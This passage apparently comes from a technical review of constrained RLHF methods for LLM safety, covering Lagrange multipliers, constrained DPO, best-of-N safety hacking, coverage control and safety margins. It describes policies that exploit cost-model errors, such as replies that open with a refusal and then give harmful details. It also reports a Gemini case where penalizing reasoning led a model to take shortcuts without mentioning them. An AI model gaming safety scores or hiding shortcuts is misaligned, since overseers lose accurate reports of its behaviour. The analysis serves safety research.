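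Dai and colleagues isolated the effect of the changing multiplier by training models to maximize $r-\nu c$ with seven fixed weights $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved both less than Safe RLHF did.

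In theory, a fixed weight equal to the best multiplier should lead to the same policy. The best weight may have fallen between the values tested, such as 2 and 5. The comparison also may not have held the KL penalty constant. As written, the penalty grows with the multiplier in the Safe RLHF objective but not with the weight in the fixed-weight objective. The result therefore shows that updating the multiplier saves a developer from searching for a weight, but not that it leads to a better policy than the right fixed weight would.

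### Relabelling where the policy has moved

The first cost model learned from labelled replies to mostly existing prompts. Training the language model against it changed the replies, and the old labels provide little information about the new ones. For example, when a red-teamer asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed which weapons might suit. A cost model that associates refusals with safety could easily give such a reply too low a cost.

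Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. It then generated three to six replies to each prompt, annotators labelled them, and Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models. As with Gaurav and colleagues' method for learning constraints from experts, correcting the cost model this way depends on continued checking. Nobody retrained the policy after testing Beaver-v3, so any remaining errors in the last cost model stayed in the final policy.

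The classification accuracies fell after the first round, probably because successful attacks and partial refusals are harder to classify. The drop does not measure how quickly a cost model goes out of date. Testing the first cost model on replies from the second round would measure that directly.

Each round also changes the reference model for the KL penalty. The second round uses Beaver-v1 instead of Alpaca-7B, so three rounds can move the policy much further from its starting point than a single round with the same penalty, which makes fresh labels more important.

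For quick evaluations, Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds. Its scores are weak evidence of safety, because it was trained with the same annotators and loss, and much of the same data, as the cost models that guided training. If annotators tended to overlook some kind of harm, all of these models would score it as safe. The unified model also misclassifies about 14% of test replies, nearly six times the share of Beaver-v3's replies that people judged harmful, so it is poorly suited to measuring a rate that low.

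### What the training traces show

Dai and colleagues plotted the multiplier and the moving average of cost for the first round. They report that the multiplier shrinks when the policy meets the limit, which keeps training from sacrificing helpfulness for harmlessness. But a moving average can hide short swings in cost, and the later rounds used a step size four times as large.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 7-billion-parameter models that take images as well as text. They capped the multiplier because basic updates to it could make training collapse. In their trace, the cost starts above the limit and the multiplier quickly reaches the cap, where it stays while the policy becomes safer. The multiplier, reward and cost then oscillate, with the cost near the limit. Finally, reward and cost level off and the multiplier falls to zero.

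The multiplier can fall only while the measured cost is below the limit, so the policy stopped hugging the boundary in the last phase. Perhaps extra cost no longer brought extra reward, in which case zero is the correct multiplier. But the multiplier's trace would look the same if training ended before the policy drifted back towards the limit. Also, if a policy needs a multiplier above the cap, it will stay over the limit however long training lasts.

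Ji and colleagues trained one of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B, with both fixed multipliers and multipliers updated during training. Results with a fixed multiplier depended heavily on its value, and extreme values sometimes produced gibberish. When the multiplier was updated, the trained model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value.

GPT-4o compared three models trained with Safe RLHF-V to their original versions on the paper's own test set. The trained models won 58% to 69% of the comparisons on safety and 63% to 77% on helpfulness. One of the same models, when trained for safety alone, won 96% of its safety comparisons, so the constrained version gave up a good deal of safety for helpfulness.

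Harm was also harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%, barely better than chance. With 30,000, the reward model ranked 86.3% correctly and the cost model 80.4%.

The traces in *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) show the clearest oscillation. The team trained a GPT-2 model to generate test prompts for chatbots, with limits on two classifier scores. The safety cost oscillated, and its multiplier followed with a slight delay, as the spring equation predicts. Early in training the multiplier rose sharply to its cap and stayed beyond the range of the published chart for about 200 steps. Stricter limits led to higher multipliers. The multiplier for the second constraint, which kept the text readable, had smaller oscillations.

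The oscillation occurred even though Zhao and colleagues included a KL penalty and an entropy bonus in their objective, so those terms do not always stop it. They consider the oscillation helpful because they want varied text from the whole of training and have little use for the final policy. It would be a problem for a chatbot developer, who releases the final policy.

### Training directly on comparisons

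Optimistic updates and the fixed penalty in CS-RLHF both keep the reinforcement-learning stage. Other methods replace it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the exact solution for a KL penalty. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for a reward $r$, then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

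The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone, and training can fit the policy to those choices directly.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) proposed C-DPO, an early constrained version of DPO, because its authors found constrained reinforcement learning computationally demanding and often unstable. C-DPO still uses reward and cost models, but it relabels the comparisons by the combined score $r-\lambda c$ and then applies DPO. It also still adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, using what *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls dual gradient descent.

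Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training separate reward and cost models. They first use DPO on the helpfulness comparisons to obtain $\pi_r$. They then train a second policy $\pi$ on the harm comparisons. After cancellation, their formula for the probability that annotators judge $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

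The second policy therefore lowers the probability of the more harmful reply relative to the helpful model. The original reference model no longer appears, so this is ordinary DPO with $\pi_r$ as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the penalty strength. With a fixed $\lambda$, it seems to be the same two-stage approach as in the earlier *Stepwise Alignment* paper.

Small differences in the labels can have large effects. If $\lambda=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, and annotators judge one reply more harmful than another 52.5% of the time, that corresponds to a cost gap of 0.1. At the exact optimum, this gap divides the odds of the more harmful reply by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

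In the full algorithm, people label samples of the current policy's replies, and the algorithm uses the estimated cost to update the multiplier. The guarantee covers a policy picked at random from all the updates, so it does not apply to the last iterate. To save money, Du and colleagues implemented two simpler versions, one with a fixed multiplier and one that updates it using Safe RLHF's unified cost model.

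The second version starts from a policy trained at $\lambda=2$ and runs for only 20 steps. Its published trace shows the multiplier rising while the cost is over the limit and falling once it is below. Twenty steps are too few to tell whether the multiplier would settle or oscillate. (The Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF-V and DiveR-CT papers also publish multiplier traces, as described above.)

Du and colleagues also tried four cost limits. The costs and rewards here come from Safe RLHF's first-round models.

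| Cost limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

When the limit rose by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, the average cost rose by 1.49, about 300 times as much. Training and testing used different cost models and prompts, but a difference in scale is unlikely to explain a factor that large. More likely, the runs stopped while the policy was still changing quickly, so a small change in the limit or chance variation between runs led to a very different final policy.

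In another table in the same paper, the fixed version with $\lambda=3$ has an average cost of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14, both better than the adaptive version's results at its chosen limit of 1.495. This is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' report that the adaptive version performed significantly better than the fixed one.

Beaver-v3 scored better than both versions on the Safe RLHF test prompts, while Du and colleagues' models did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The scoring models had guided the first round of Beaver's training, which may have favoured Beaver-v3, but GPT-4 also preferred Beaver-v3 on the Safe RLHF prompts. The main advantage of the fixed version is that it uses less memory. It trains on one 96 GB GPU, whereas Beaver-v3 needed eight 80 GB GPUs.

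### SafeDPO

SafeDPO removes the cost model and the multiplier. It uses a dataset in which each reply in a comparison is labeled safe or unsafe (*Suan*, 2026). When the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO makes the safe reply the preferred one. It then applies DPO to the resulting data. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, the loss adds a margin, which *BSO* (2026) describes as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective.

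SafeDPO has no multiplier that could oscillate. It also has no cost limit for the policy to hug, so the developer cannot choose an average cost. Because SafeDPO trains on a fixed set of replies, it receives no labels for new kinds of reply that the policy starts to produce, unless someone collects them.

Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO performed substantially worse than their own method. However, they left out an extra fine-tuning stage that the SafeDPO paper recommends so that every method would start from the same model, and the result may therefore understate how well the full SafeDPO recipe performs.

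### Setting the trade-off at the time of use

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and choose among its replies, as Chittepu and colleagues do in Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). In the simplest form of LARA, the model generates 20 replies to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the multiplier $\lambda$ once, using 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each, all scored for reward and cost. For each trial value of $\lambda$, they weighted each reply by $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$ and computed the weighted average cost. This average never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the value that meets the limit. Ten halvings narrow a range of 0 to 2 to a width of 0.002. The policy does not change during the search, so the feedback that causes oscillation is absent.

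These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B at different limits.

| Cost limit | Calibrated multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

At a limit of −3, the constraint does not bind and the multiplier is zero. At lower limits, the cost follows the limit closely, and the multiplier rises steeply as the limit approaches the lowest cost that selection can achieve. At most of these limits, the cost is about 0.13 below the limit, possibly because picking the best of 20 replies differs slightly from the weighting used in the calibration.

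The limits have no clear absolute meaning. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, which on its own leaves the zero point arbitrary. They chose limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, based on how each model scored before selection. A model that meets its limit therefore gives replies that the cost model scores as safer than the starting model's, but those replies may still be unsafe.

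When scored with Safe RLHF's unified models, LARA's replies were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best of all the methods, but it requires full fine-tuning. LARA can adopt a new limit after a quick recalibration, though it must generate and score 20 replies for every answer. Selecting the best of many replies is also vulnerable to safety hacking. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the calibration test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these experiments, and again met the limit.

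When GPT-4o-mini rated the replies instead, LARA's helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed across multipliers of 0, about 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified models, so they may both have reflected general quality, and a gain in harmlessness could have cancelled out a loss in helpfulness. But the ratings would also hardly change if a higher multiplier mostly selected replies that score well under Safe RLHF's family of cost models without being much safer. Human safety labels for replies at each multiplier would help distinguish the two explanations.

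## Harmful outputs that the safety model accepts

Raising the multiplier makes a low cost score more valuable, even if the score is wrong. If the cost model scores a harmful response as safe (a false acceptance), training under a harm limit can make that response much more common while the measured cost stays on target.

### One wrong score

Suppose the chatbot with a harmless response A and a harmful response B also has a response C, which is as harmful as B but earns slightly more reward. The cost model gives C the same score as A. C might open with a refusal and then give the dangerous details, much as Beaver-v1 did when asked about murder weapons. The cost limit is 0 and the KL penalty has strength $\beta=0.5$.

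| Response | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Reference share | Share with no multiplier | Share at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | 49.5% | 1.7% | 19% |
| B | 3 | +1 | +1 | 49.5% | 95.4% | 50% |
| C | 3.2 | +1 | −1 | 1% | 2.9% | 31% |

The multiplier that meets the limit is about 0.76. The measured average cost is then exactly 0, but 81% of the responses are harmful and the true average cost is 0.62.

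The limit holds B to half of the responses. A and C have the same cost score, so their split of the other half depends only on their rewards and reference probabilities. C's extra reward of 2.2 multiplies its odds relative to A by $e^{4.4}$, or about 81, so C becomes more common than A despite starting out about 50 times rarer.

The constraint mostly replaces one harmful response, B, with another, C. It takes 45 percentage points from B, of which 28 go to C and 17 to A. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, A, B and C score $1+\lambda$, $3-\lambda$ and $3.2+\lambda$. With the correct cost, C would score $3.2-\lambda$, so the safety model's error adds $2\lambda$ to its score, or about 1.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.76. Each increase of 0.1 in $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of C against B by about 1.5, so a tighter limit, which raises $\lambda$, makes C more common.

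This cost model misjudges 1% of the reference model's responses but 31% of the trained policy's. Testing it on the reference model's responses would therefore overstate its accuracy on the policy's. Unlike a cost critic's errors, these errors show up only when people label the trained policy's own responses, as Safe RLHF's annotators did between rounds.

### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues analyse false acceptances in systems that choose among sampled replies without changing the policy. In constrained best-of-N selection, the system draws $N$ independent replies from a reference model and discards those whose learned safety score is below a threshold $b$. It returns the remaining reply with the highest learned reward, or gives no answer if none remain. Safety hacking occurs when the returned reply passes this test but violates the true safety criterion.

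The filter lets some harmful replies through, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. Choosing by reward can then cause amplification, where the system returns harmful replies more often than they occur among the accepted replies.

In the three-response example, a filter would reject B and accept A and C. C makes up about 2% of the accepted responses. Because C has a higher reward than A, the system returns C whenever at least one of the $N$ samples is C. This happens with probability $1-0.99^N$, which is 18% for 20 samples and 92% for 256.

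Real replies have a range of rewards, so the outcome depends on how often each kind scores very high. For a given prompt, let $\Psi_S(t)$ be the probability that one sampled reply is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above $t$. Let $\Psi_H(t)$ be the same probability for a harmful reply. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability $P_N$ of safety hacking satisfies

$$P_N\ \ge\ \big(1-\Psi_S(t)\big)^N-\big(1-\Psi_S(t)-\Psi_H(t)\big)^N,$$

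$$P_N\ \le\ 1-\big(1-\Psi_H(s)\big)^N+\big(1-\Psi_H(s)-\Psi_S(s)\big)^N$$

for any reward levels $t$ and $s$. The lower bound is the probability that at least one accepted harmful reply scores above $t$ and no accepted safe reply does. In that case, the system must return a harmful reply. The upper bound reverses the argument: if some accepted safe reply scores above $s$ and no accepted harmful reply does, the system must return a safe one.

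Suppose 1% of all samples are harmful and 0.1% are safe, with both groups accepted and above some reward level. With 256 samples, the bounds on the probability of hacking are 72% and 98%, even if safe samples are far more common overall.

As $N$ grows, the system returns replies with ever higher rewards. Wachi and colleagues show that $P_N$ tends to 1 if there are reward levels $t_N$ with

$$N\,\Psi_S(t_N)\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\,\Psi_H(t_N)\to\infty.$$

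These products are the expected numbers of safe and harmful accepted samples above the level. The condition means that harmful accepted replies have the heavier upper tail, so a long enough search finds many harmful replies at reward levels that safe replies hardly ever reach. If this is true for a fraction $\rho$ of prompts, the overall rate of hacking eventually reaches at least $\rho$. The bounds also show that if safe replies have the heavier tail, more samples make hacking less likely.

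### Why a small average error is not enough

Safety hacking can happen even when the filter and reward model are very accurate. Wachi and colleagues prove this using an example with two possible replies, a safe one and a harmful one that has probability $\varepsilon$. The filter gives the harmful reply a safety score of exactly $b$, so it passes. Both replies have a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores the harmful one a small amount $\xi$ too high.

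The root-mean-square errors are $b\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the filter and $\xi\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the reward model, and both approach zero as the harmful reply becomes rarer. The probability of hacking is still $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at least $1-\delta$ once

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta.$$

For example, if the harmful reply appears once in 10,000 samples, $b=0.95$ and $\xi=0.1$, the two errors are about 0.01 and 0.001. But a search over 30,000 samples still returns the harmful reply 95% of the time. Making $\xi$ smaller doesn't change this rate, because the selection depends only on which reward is higher.

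Hacking can occur even when the reward model is accurate. A complete answer to a dangerous request may be more helpful to the person asking than any safe reply, as in Safe RLHF's serial-killer example. The distribution of helpfulness scores then has a heavier tail for harmful replies than for safe ones, and hacking is possible if the safety model wrongly accepts even a few of the harmful replies.

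### A toy problem and 714 prompts

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a problem with known answers. Each sampled reply had a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being harmful and accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Among accepted replies, safe ones had a true reward of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe replies and 1.0 for harmful ones.

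With one sample, 2.3% of the returned replies were harmful. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were harmful, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200. About 3,200 of the 8,192 samples are safe replies that the safety model accepts, and the highest learned reward among them is typically about 1.5. Only about 82 are harmful replies that it accepts, but their learned rewards have larger errors, so the highest is about 2.6.

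Changing the size of the errors on harmful replies confirmed this explanation. When their standard deviation was 0.6, hacking reached 69.7% at 8,192 samples. When it was 0.2, the same as for safe replies, hacking fell to zero by 32 samples. Drawing more samples made the system safer in the second case because the reward model then ranked the best safe replies above the harmful ones.

The language-model test used 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 replies. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered them with a threshold of 0.95, and Safe RLHF's first-round reward model, Beaver, ranked the remaining replies. A separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful behaviour, served as a proxy for the true safety criterion.

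Wachi and colleagues then replaced one component at a time, first Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and then Llama Guard with Google's ShieldGemma. They divided the harmful replies into those returned when no safe reply had passed the filter and those that outranked a safe alternative.

| Filter and reward model | Samples | Harmful replies returned | No safe reply available | Outranked a safe reply |
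|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With 256 samples, a safe reply was nearly always available, so the remaining hacking came mostly from the ranking. Comparing Beaver with Skywork is the most informative, because the replies, filter decisions and safety labels were identical. Beaver gave more of its highest scores to harmful replies than Skywork did.

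Wachi and colleagues don't explain why the two models differ. One possible reason is that Beaver learned from helpfulness judgements alone, which would do little to lower its scores for harmful replies that the filter misses. A reward model trained on overall preferences might score some of those replies lower.

The increase with Beaver is much smaller than in the toy problem, and the result depends on automated labels. A reply counts as hacked when Llama Guard accepts it and HarmBench's classifier labels it harmful, so some replies counted as hacked may be harmless ones that the classifier mislabeled. The rates also leave out prompts for which no reply passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, these made up 14.2% of prompts at one sample and 1.3% at 256. If they count as safe, the share of all prompts that received a harmful reply rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

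Moderate selection can still help. Pandit and colleagues chose among ten replies using their fixed-penalty score and reported over 90% safe responses, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. They note that when the reward and cost models contain errors, increasing $N$ without limit may no longer lead to the best response.

### Coverage control

One way to limit amplification is to keep the final choice close to a random pick from the accepted replies. Wachi and colleagues call this coverage control. Let $\pi_{\text{acc}}$ be the distribution of the reference model's replies after filtering, and let $\pi$ be the distribution of the replies that the system finally gives. The coverage coefficient

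$$K_\pi=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{acc}}(y\mid x)}$$

is 1 when the two are identical and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on replies that are rare in $\pi_{\text{acc}}$. If a share $\kappa$ of the accepted reference replies is harmful, the harmful share under $\pi$ satisfies

$$\big|P_\pi(\text{harmful})-\kappa\big|\le\sqrt{(K_\pi-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

The bound does not contain $N$, so for a fixed coefficient, drawing more samples does not weaken it. It also makes average accuracy useful again, because

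$$\kappa\le\frac{\varepsilon_g^2}{b^2q},$$

where $\varepsilon_g$ is the filter's root-mean-square error on reference replies and $q$ is the share of replies that it accepts. With $\varepsilon_g=0.1$, $b=0.95$ and $q=0.83$, at most 1.3% of the accepted reference replies are harmful.

Constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes, is a selection method that controls coverage. It clips the learned rewards to a fixed range and maximizes the average clipped reward minus $\frac{\beta}{2}(K_\pi-1)$. The solution multiplies each accepted reply's probability by

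$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\tilde r(x,y)-m}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the clipped reward and $m$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. No reply can become more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as before, where $R$ is the width of the reward range. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a reply's weight grows exponentially with its reward.

In the three-response example, with B filtered out, $\beta=0.5$ and no clipping, cPes raises C's share from 2% to about 11%. A KL penalty of the same strength raises it to 62%. Here, "the same strength" means that the two penalties are nearly equal for small departures from the reference. The cPes penalty grows much faster when the probability of a rare response increases a lot.

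In the toy problem, cPes with $\beta=1$ held the hacking rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size, far below the roughly 34% that the bound allows. With 8,192 samples, weaker control raised the rate to 4.2% at $\beta=0.1$ and 15.2% at $\beta=0.02$.

Coverage control can't remove contamination. If 9% of the accepted replies are harmful, a random pick from them is harmful 9% of the time. The bound limits departures in both directions, so it also restrains a reward model that would have steered the system towards safe replies. This happened with Skywork, where 8.7% of the replies that cPes returned at 256 samples were harmful, compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

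### From selection to training

Chittepu and colleagues note that best-of-N selection by $r-\lambda c$, with many samples and a calibrated multiplier, corresponds to solving the KL-penalized problem under a limit on average cost. Training approximates the solution to the same problem, so either method should make harmful replies with high reward and wrongly low cost more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same drift in policies trained on learned rewards and lists how training amplifies errors in the learned score as an open problem.

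The coverage bound also applies to trained policies that give only accepted replies, such as a trained chatbot behind a safety filter. But a small KL divergence does not ensure a small coverage coefficient. Suppose an accepted harmful reply has a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 10%. The KL divergence is then only about 1.06, but the coverage coefficient is about 10,000, and the bound allows the whole increase.

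The bounds for $N$ samples do not carry over to training, because they require independent samples from a fixed reference model, and training keeps changing the model in response to earlier scores. Best-of-$N$ selection can make a reply at most $N$ times as likely, because the reply must first appear among the samples, but training has no such limit. For example, if a reply starts with a probability of one in a million and its odds double in each of 20 updates, its probability rises to about one half. Wachi and colleagues say that search methods guided by earlier scores may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but their results do not establish this.

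Once a reply passes a filter, a better safety score gives it no further advantage, and only the learned reward matters. With a multiplier, every reduction in estimated cost raises the combined score, so training also favours replies whose cost the safety model badly underestimates, even if their reward is ordinary.

Google saw a related training effect in its work on Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Openly discussed shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without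 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had no cost limit or adjustable multiplier, so this result is not evidence about constrained training in particular.

### KL penalties

A stronger KL penalty makes the false acceptance in the three-response example less common. The table compares different penalty strengths, with the multiplier chosen each time so that the measured average cost is exactly 0.

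| KL penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of C | All harmful responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 53% | 2.06 |
| 1 | 8% | 58% | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 81% | 2.68 |
| 0.25 | 49.6% | 99.6% | 3.09 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the reward rises and the measured cost stays the same, so a developer who watched only these would choose the most harmful policy. Without the penalty, the policy would always give C. Its measured cost would be −1, well below the limit, and the multiplier would be zero.

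The KL penalty applies whether the cost model scores a reply correctly or misjudges it, so it can't suppress C without also holding back useful changes.

### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers have mostly tested remedies for this kind of exploitation on reward models, where the error to avoid is a score that is too high. To save the expense of human judgements, they often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller proxy models learn from its labels, and the policy trains against a proxy. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors.

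*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used this setup to test ensembles of five proxies. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five rewards, and uncertainty-weighted optimization uses their mean minus a multiple of their variance. For a safety constraint, the worst-case rule would use the highest of several cost scores, so C would pass only if every cost model wrongly scored it as safe.

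The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not fall under either pessimistic rule. In the main experiment, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Averaging the five rewards worked without noise, but with noise the gold score eventually fell.

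Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic rules reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which had no notable effect on performance. With a single reward model, preventing exploitation required a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. An ensemble can therefore greatly reduce the KL penalty needed, but training still required a small one.

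The five proxies, like the critics in CAL, learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they could share errors. Flipping labels at random does not test for errors that annotators make consistently, such as labelling replies like C as safe.

### Behaviour-supported regularization

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to keep the policy within the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. Their method, BSPO, trains the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in its training data. The predicted next-token distribution is $\mu(a\mid s)$, where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. A token is supported if $\mu(a\mid s)>0$, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

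Dai and colleagues tested whether a reward model is more reliable on supported responses. They paired responses produced during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the new response was supported, but on only 58.10% when it was unsupported. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

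BSPO changes the target for the critic that predicts future reward:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]&\text{if }\mu(a\mid s)>0,\\[2pt] r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line is the lowest possible total reward, so training moves the policy away from unsupported tokens. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values match those in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that the idealized method steadily improves the policy until it reaches the best supported one. Language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, so a practical version needs a cutoff above zero.

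In the BSPO experiments, Alpaca-7B was trained against proxy reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and scored by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With BSPO, the proxy and gold scores both kept rising, and the final gold score was the highest of the methods tested. Policies trained with most of the other methods eventually exploited the proxy, including those trained against ensembles of four reward models. With a KL penalty, exploitation began at distances from the initial model that BSPO's policy passed without exploiting the proxy.

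One of the other methods was constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and a different group of colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses Lagrange multipliers, but it limits the learned reward instead of a safety cost. The developer first finds the point where a higher learned reward stops bringing real improvement, and training then holds the reward near that point. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the learned reward stayed near its threshold while the gold score, the measure of true quality, kept changing. Similarly, a measured cost of 0 in the three-response example is compatible with anything from 53% to nearly 100% harmful responses. The multiplier also made training unstable.

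BSPO would remove response C only if C contained a token that the training data did not support. If the data include partial refusals that annotators wrongly labelled safe, C is supported, and BSPO does not change its score. Even on supported responses, the proxy disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of pairs. Dai and colleagues suggest extending BSPO to training with several learned scores, but these experiments used only a reward, so they do not show how well it would work on a cost model.

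## Safety margins and stricter forms of the limit

A policy that hugs the limit has no room for error. The simplest protection is a safety margin $m$: the developer trains against a stricter limit than the one that must hold,

$$\hat J_C(\pi)\le d-m.$$

The chatbot has two possible responses, A (reward 1, cost −1) and the harmful B (reward 3, cost +1). Lowering the cost limit from 0 to −0.5 cuts the share of harmful responses from 50% to 25% and the average reward from 2 to 1.5. The margin of 0.5 reduces the average reward by 0.5 because the multiplier, the reward lost per unit of tightening, is 1. On a curved frontier, the multiplier rises as the limit tightens, so each extra unit of margin reduces reward by more than the last.

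### What the margin has to cover

Sampling noise is the easiest part to calculate. For the robot that gets wedged for 200 steps in one run out of ten, the average cost measured over 100 runs has a standard error of 6. A margin of about 10 (1.64 × 6) keeps the risk of an unnoticed violation near 5%. With 1,000 runs, a margin of about 3 is enough.

The margin must also cover estimation error. If the multiplier relies on a cost critic whose predictions are 3 units too low, the margin must be 3 units larger. It has to cover the error at the policy where training ends. Thind and colleagues' margin hardly reduced failures because they set it using random designs.

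Oscillation matters because developers deploy the last iterate. The two-response run that alternated between 14% and 86% harmful responses had average costs of −0.72 and +0.72. If the swings stayed the same size, a margin of 0.72 would keep even the worse policy within the limit, but it would reduce reward by about 0.7 units, more than damping the oscillation would.

Biases add directly, but independent random errors partly cancel, so two such errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a combined standard deviation of 5, not 7.

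### Margins that shrink with more data

Several proofs show that a margin can remove violations without slowing learning much. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies problems with finitely many states and actions, where the algorithm learns over $K$ episodes.

Their first algorithm starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that the developer already knows to be strictly within the limit. It raises the estimated cost of each action by an allowance proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of times it has tried that action in that state. It runs $\pi_0$ until the data show that other policies are safe even with the allowance, and then picks the most promising of those. With a probability the developer chooses, every policy it uses has an expected cost within the limit. The total reward lost during learning grows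 at most like

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{d-J_C(\pi_0)},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. Four times as many episodes therefore halve the average loss per episode, but a starting policy close to the limit makes learning slow.

The second algorithm requires only that a strictly safe policy exists and that its safety cost is known. It uses a multiplier and a single margin that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$ at episode $k$. Over $K$ episodes, the sum of the margins grows like $\sqrt K$, which cancels the growth in the other errors and keeps the total violation below a constant, however long learning lasts. This total is not guaranteed to be zero, and it lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

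The constants in the formula are far too large to use directly. In a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, where an episode's total safety cost is at most 10, the formula's margin at 95% confidence takes about 12 billion episodes to fall to 2. Until then, the tightened problem may have no solution, though the multiplier still gives the algorithm a policy to run.

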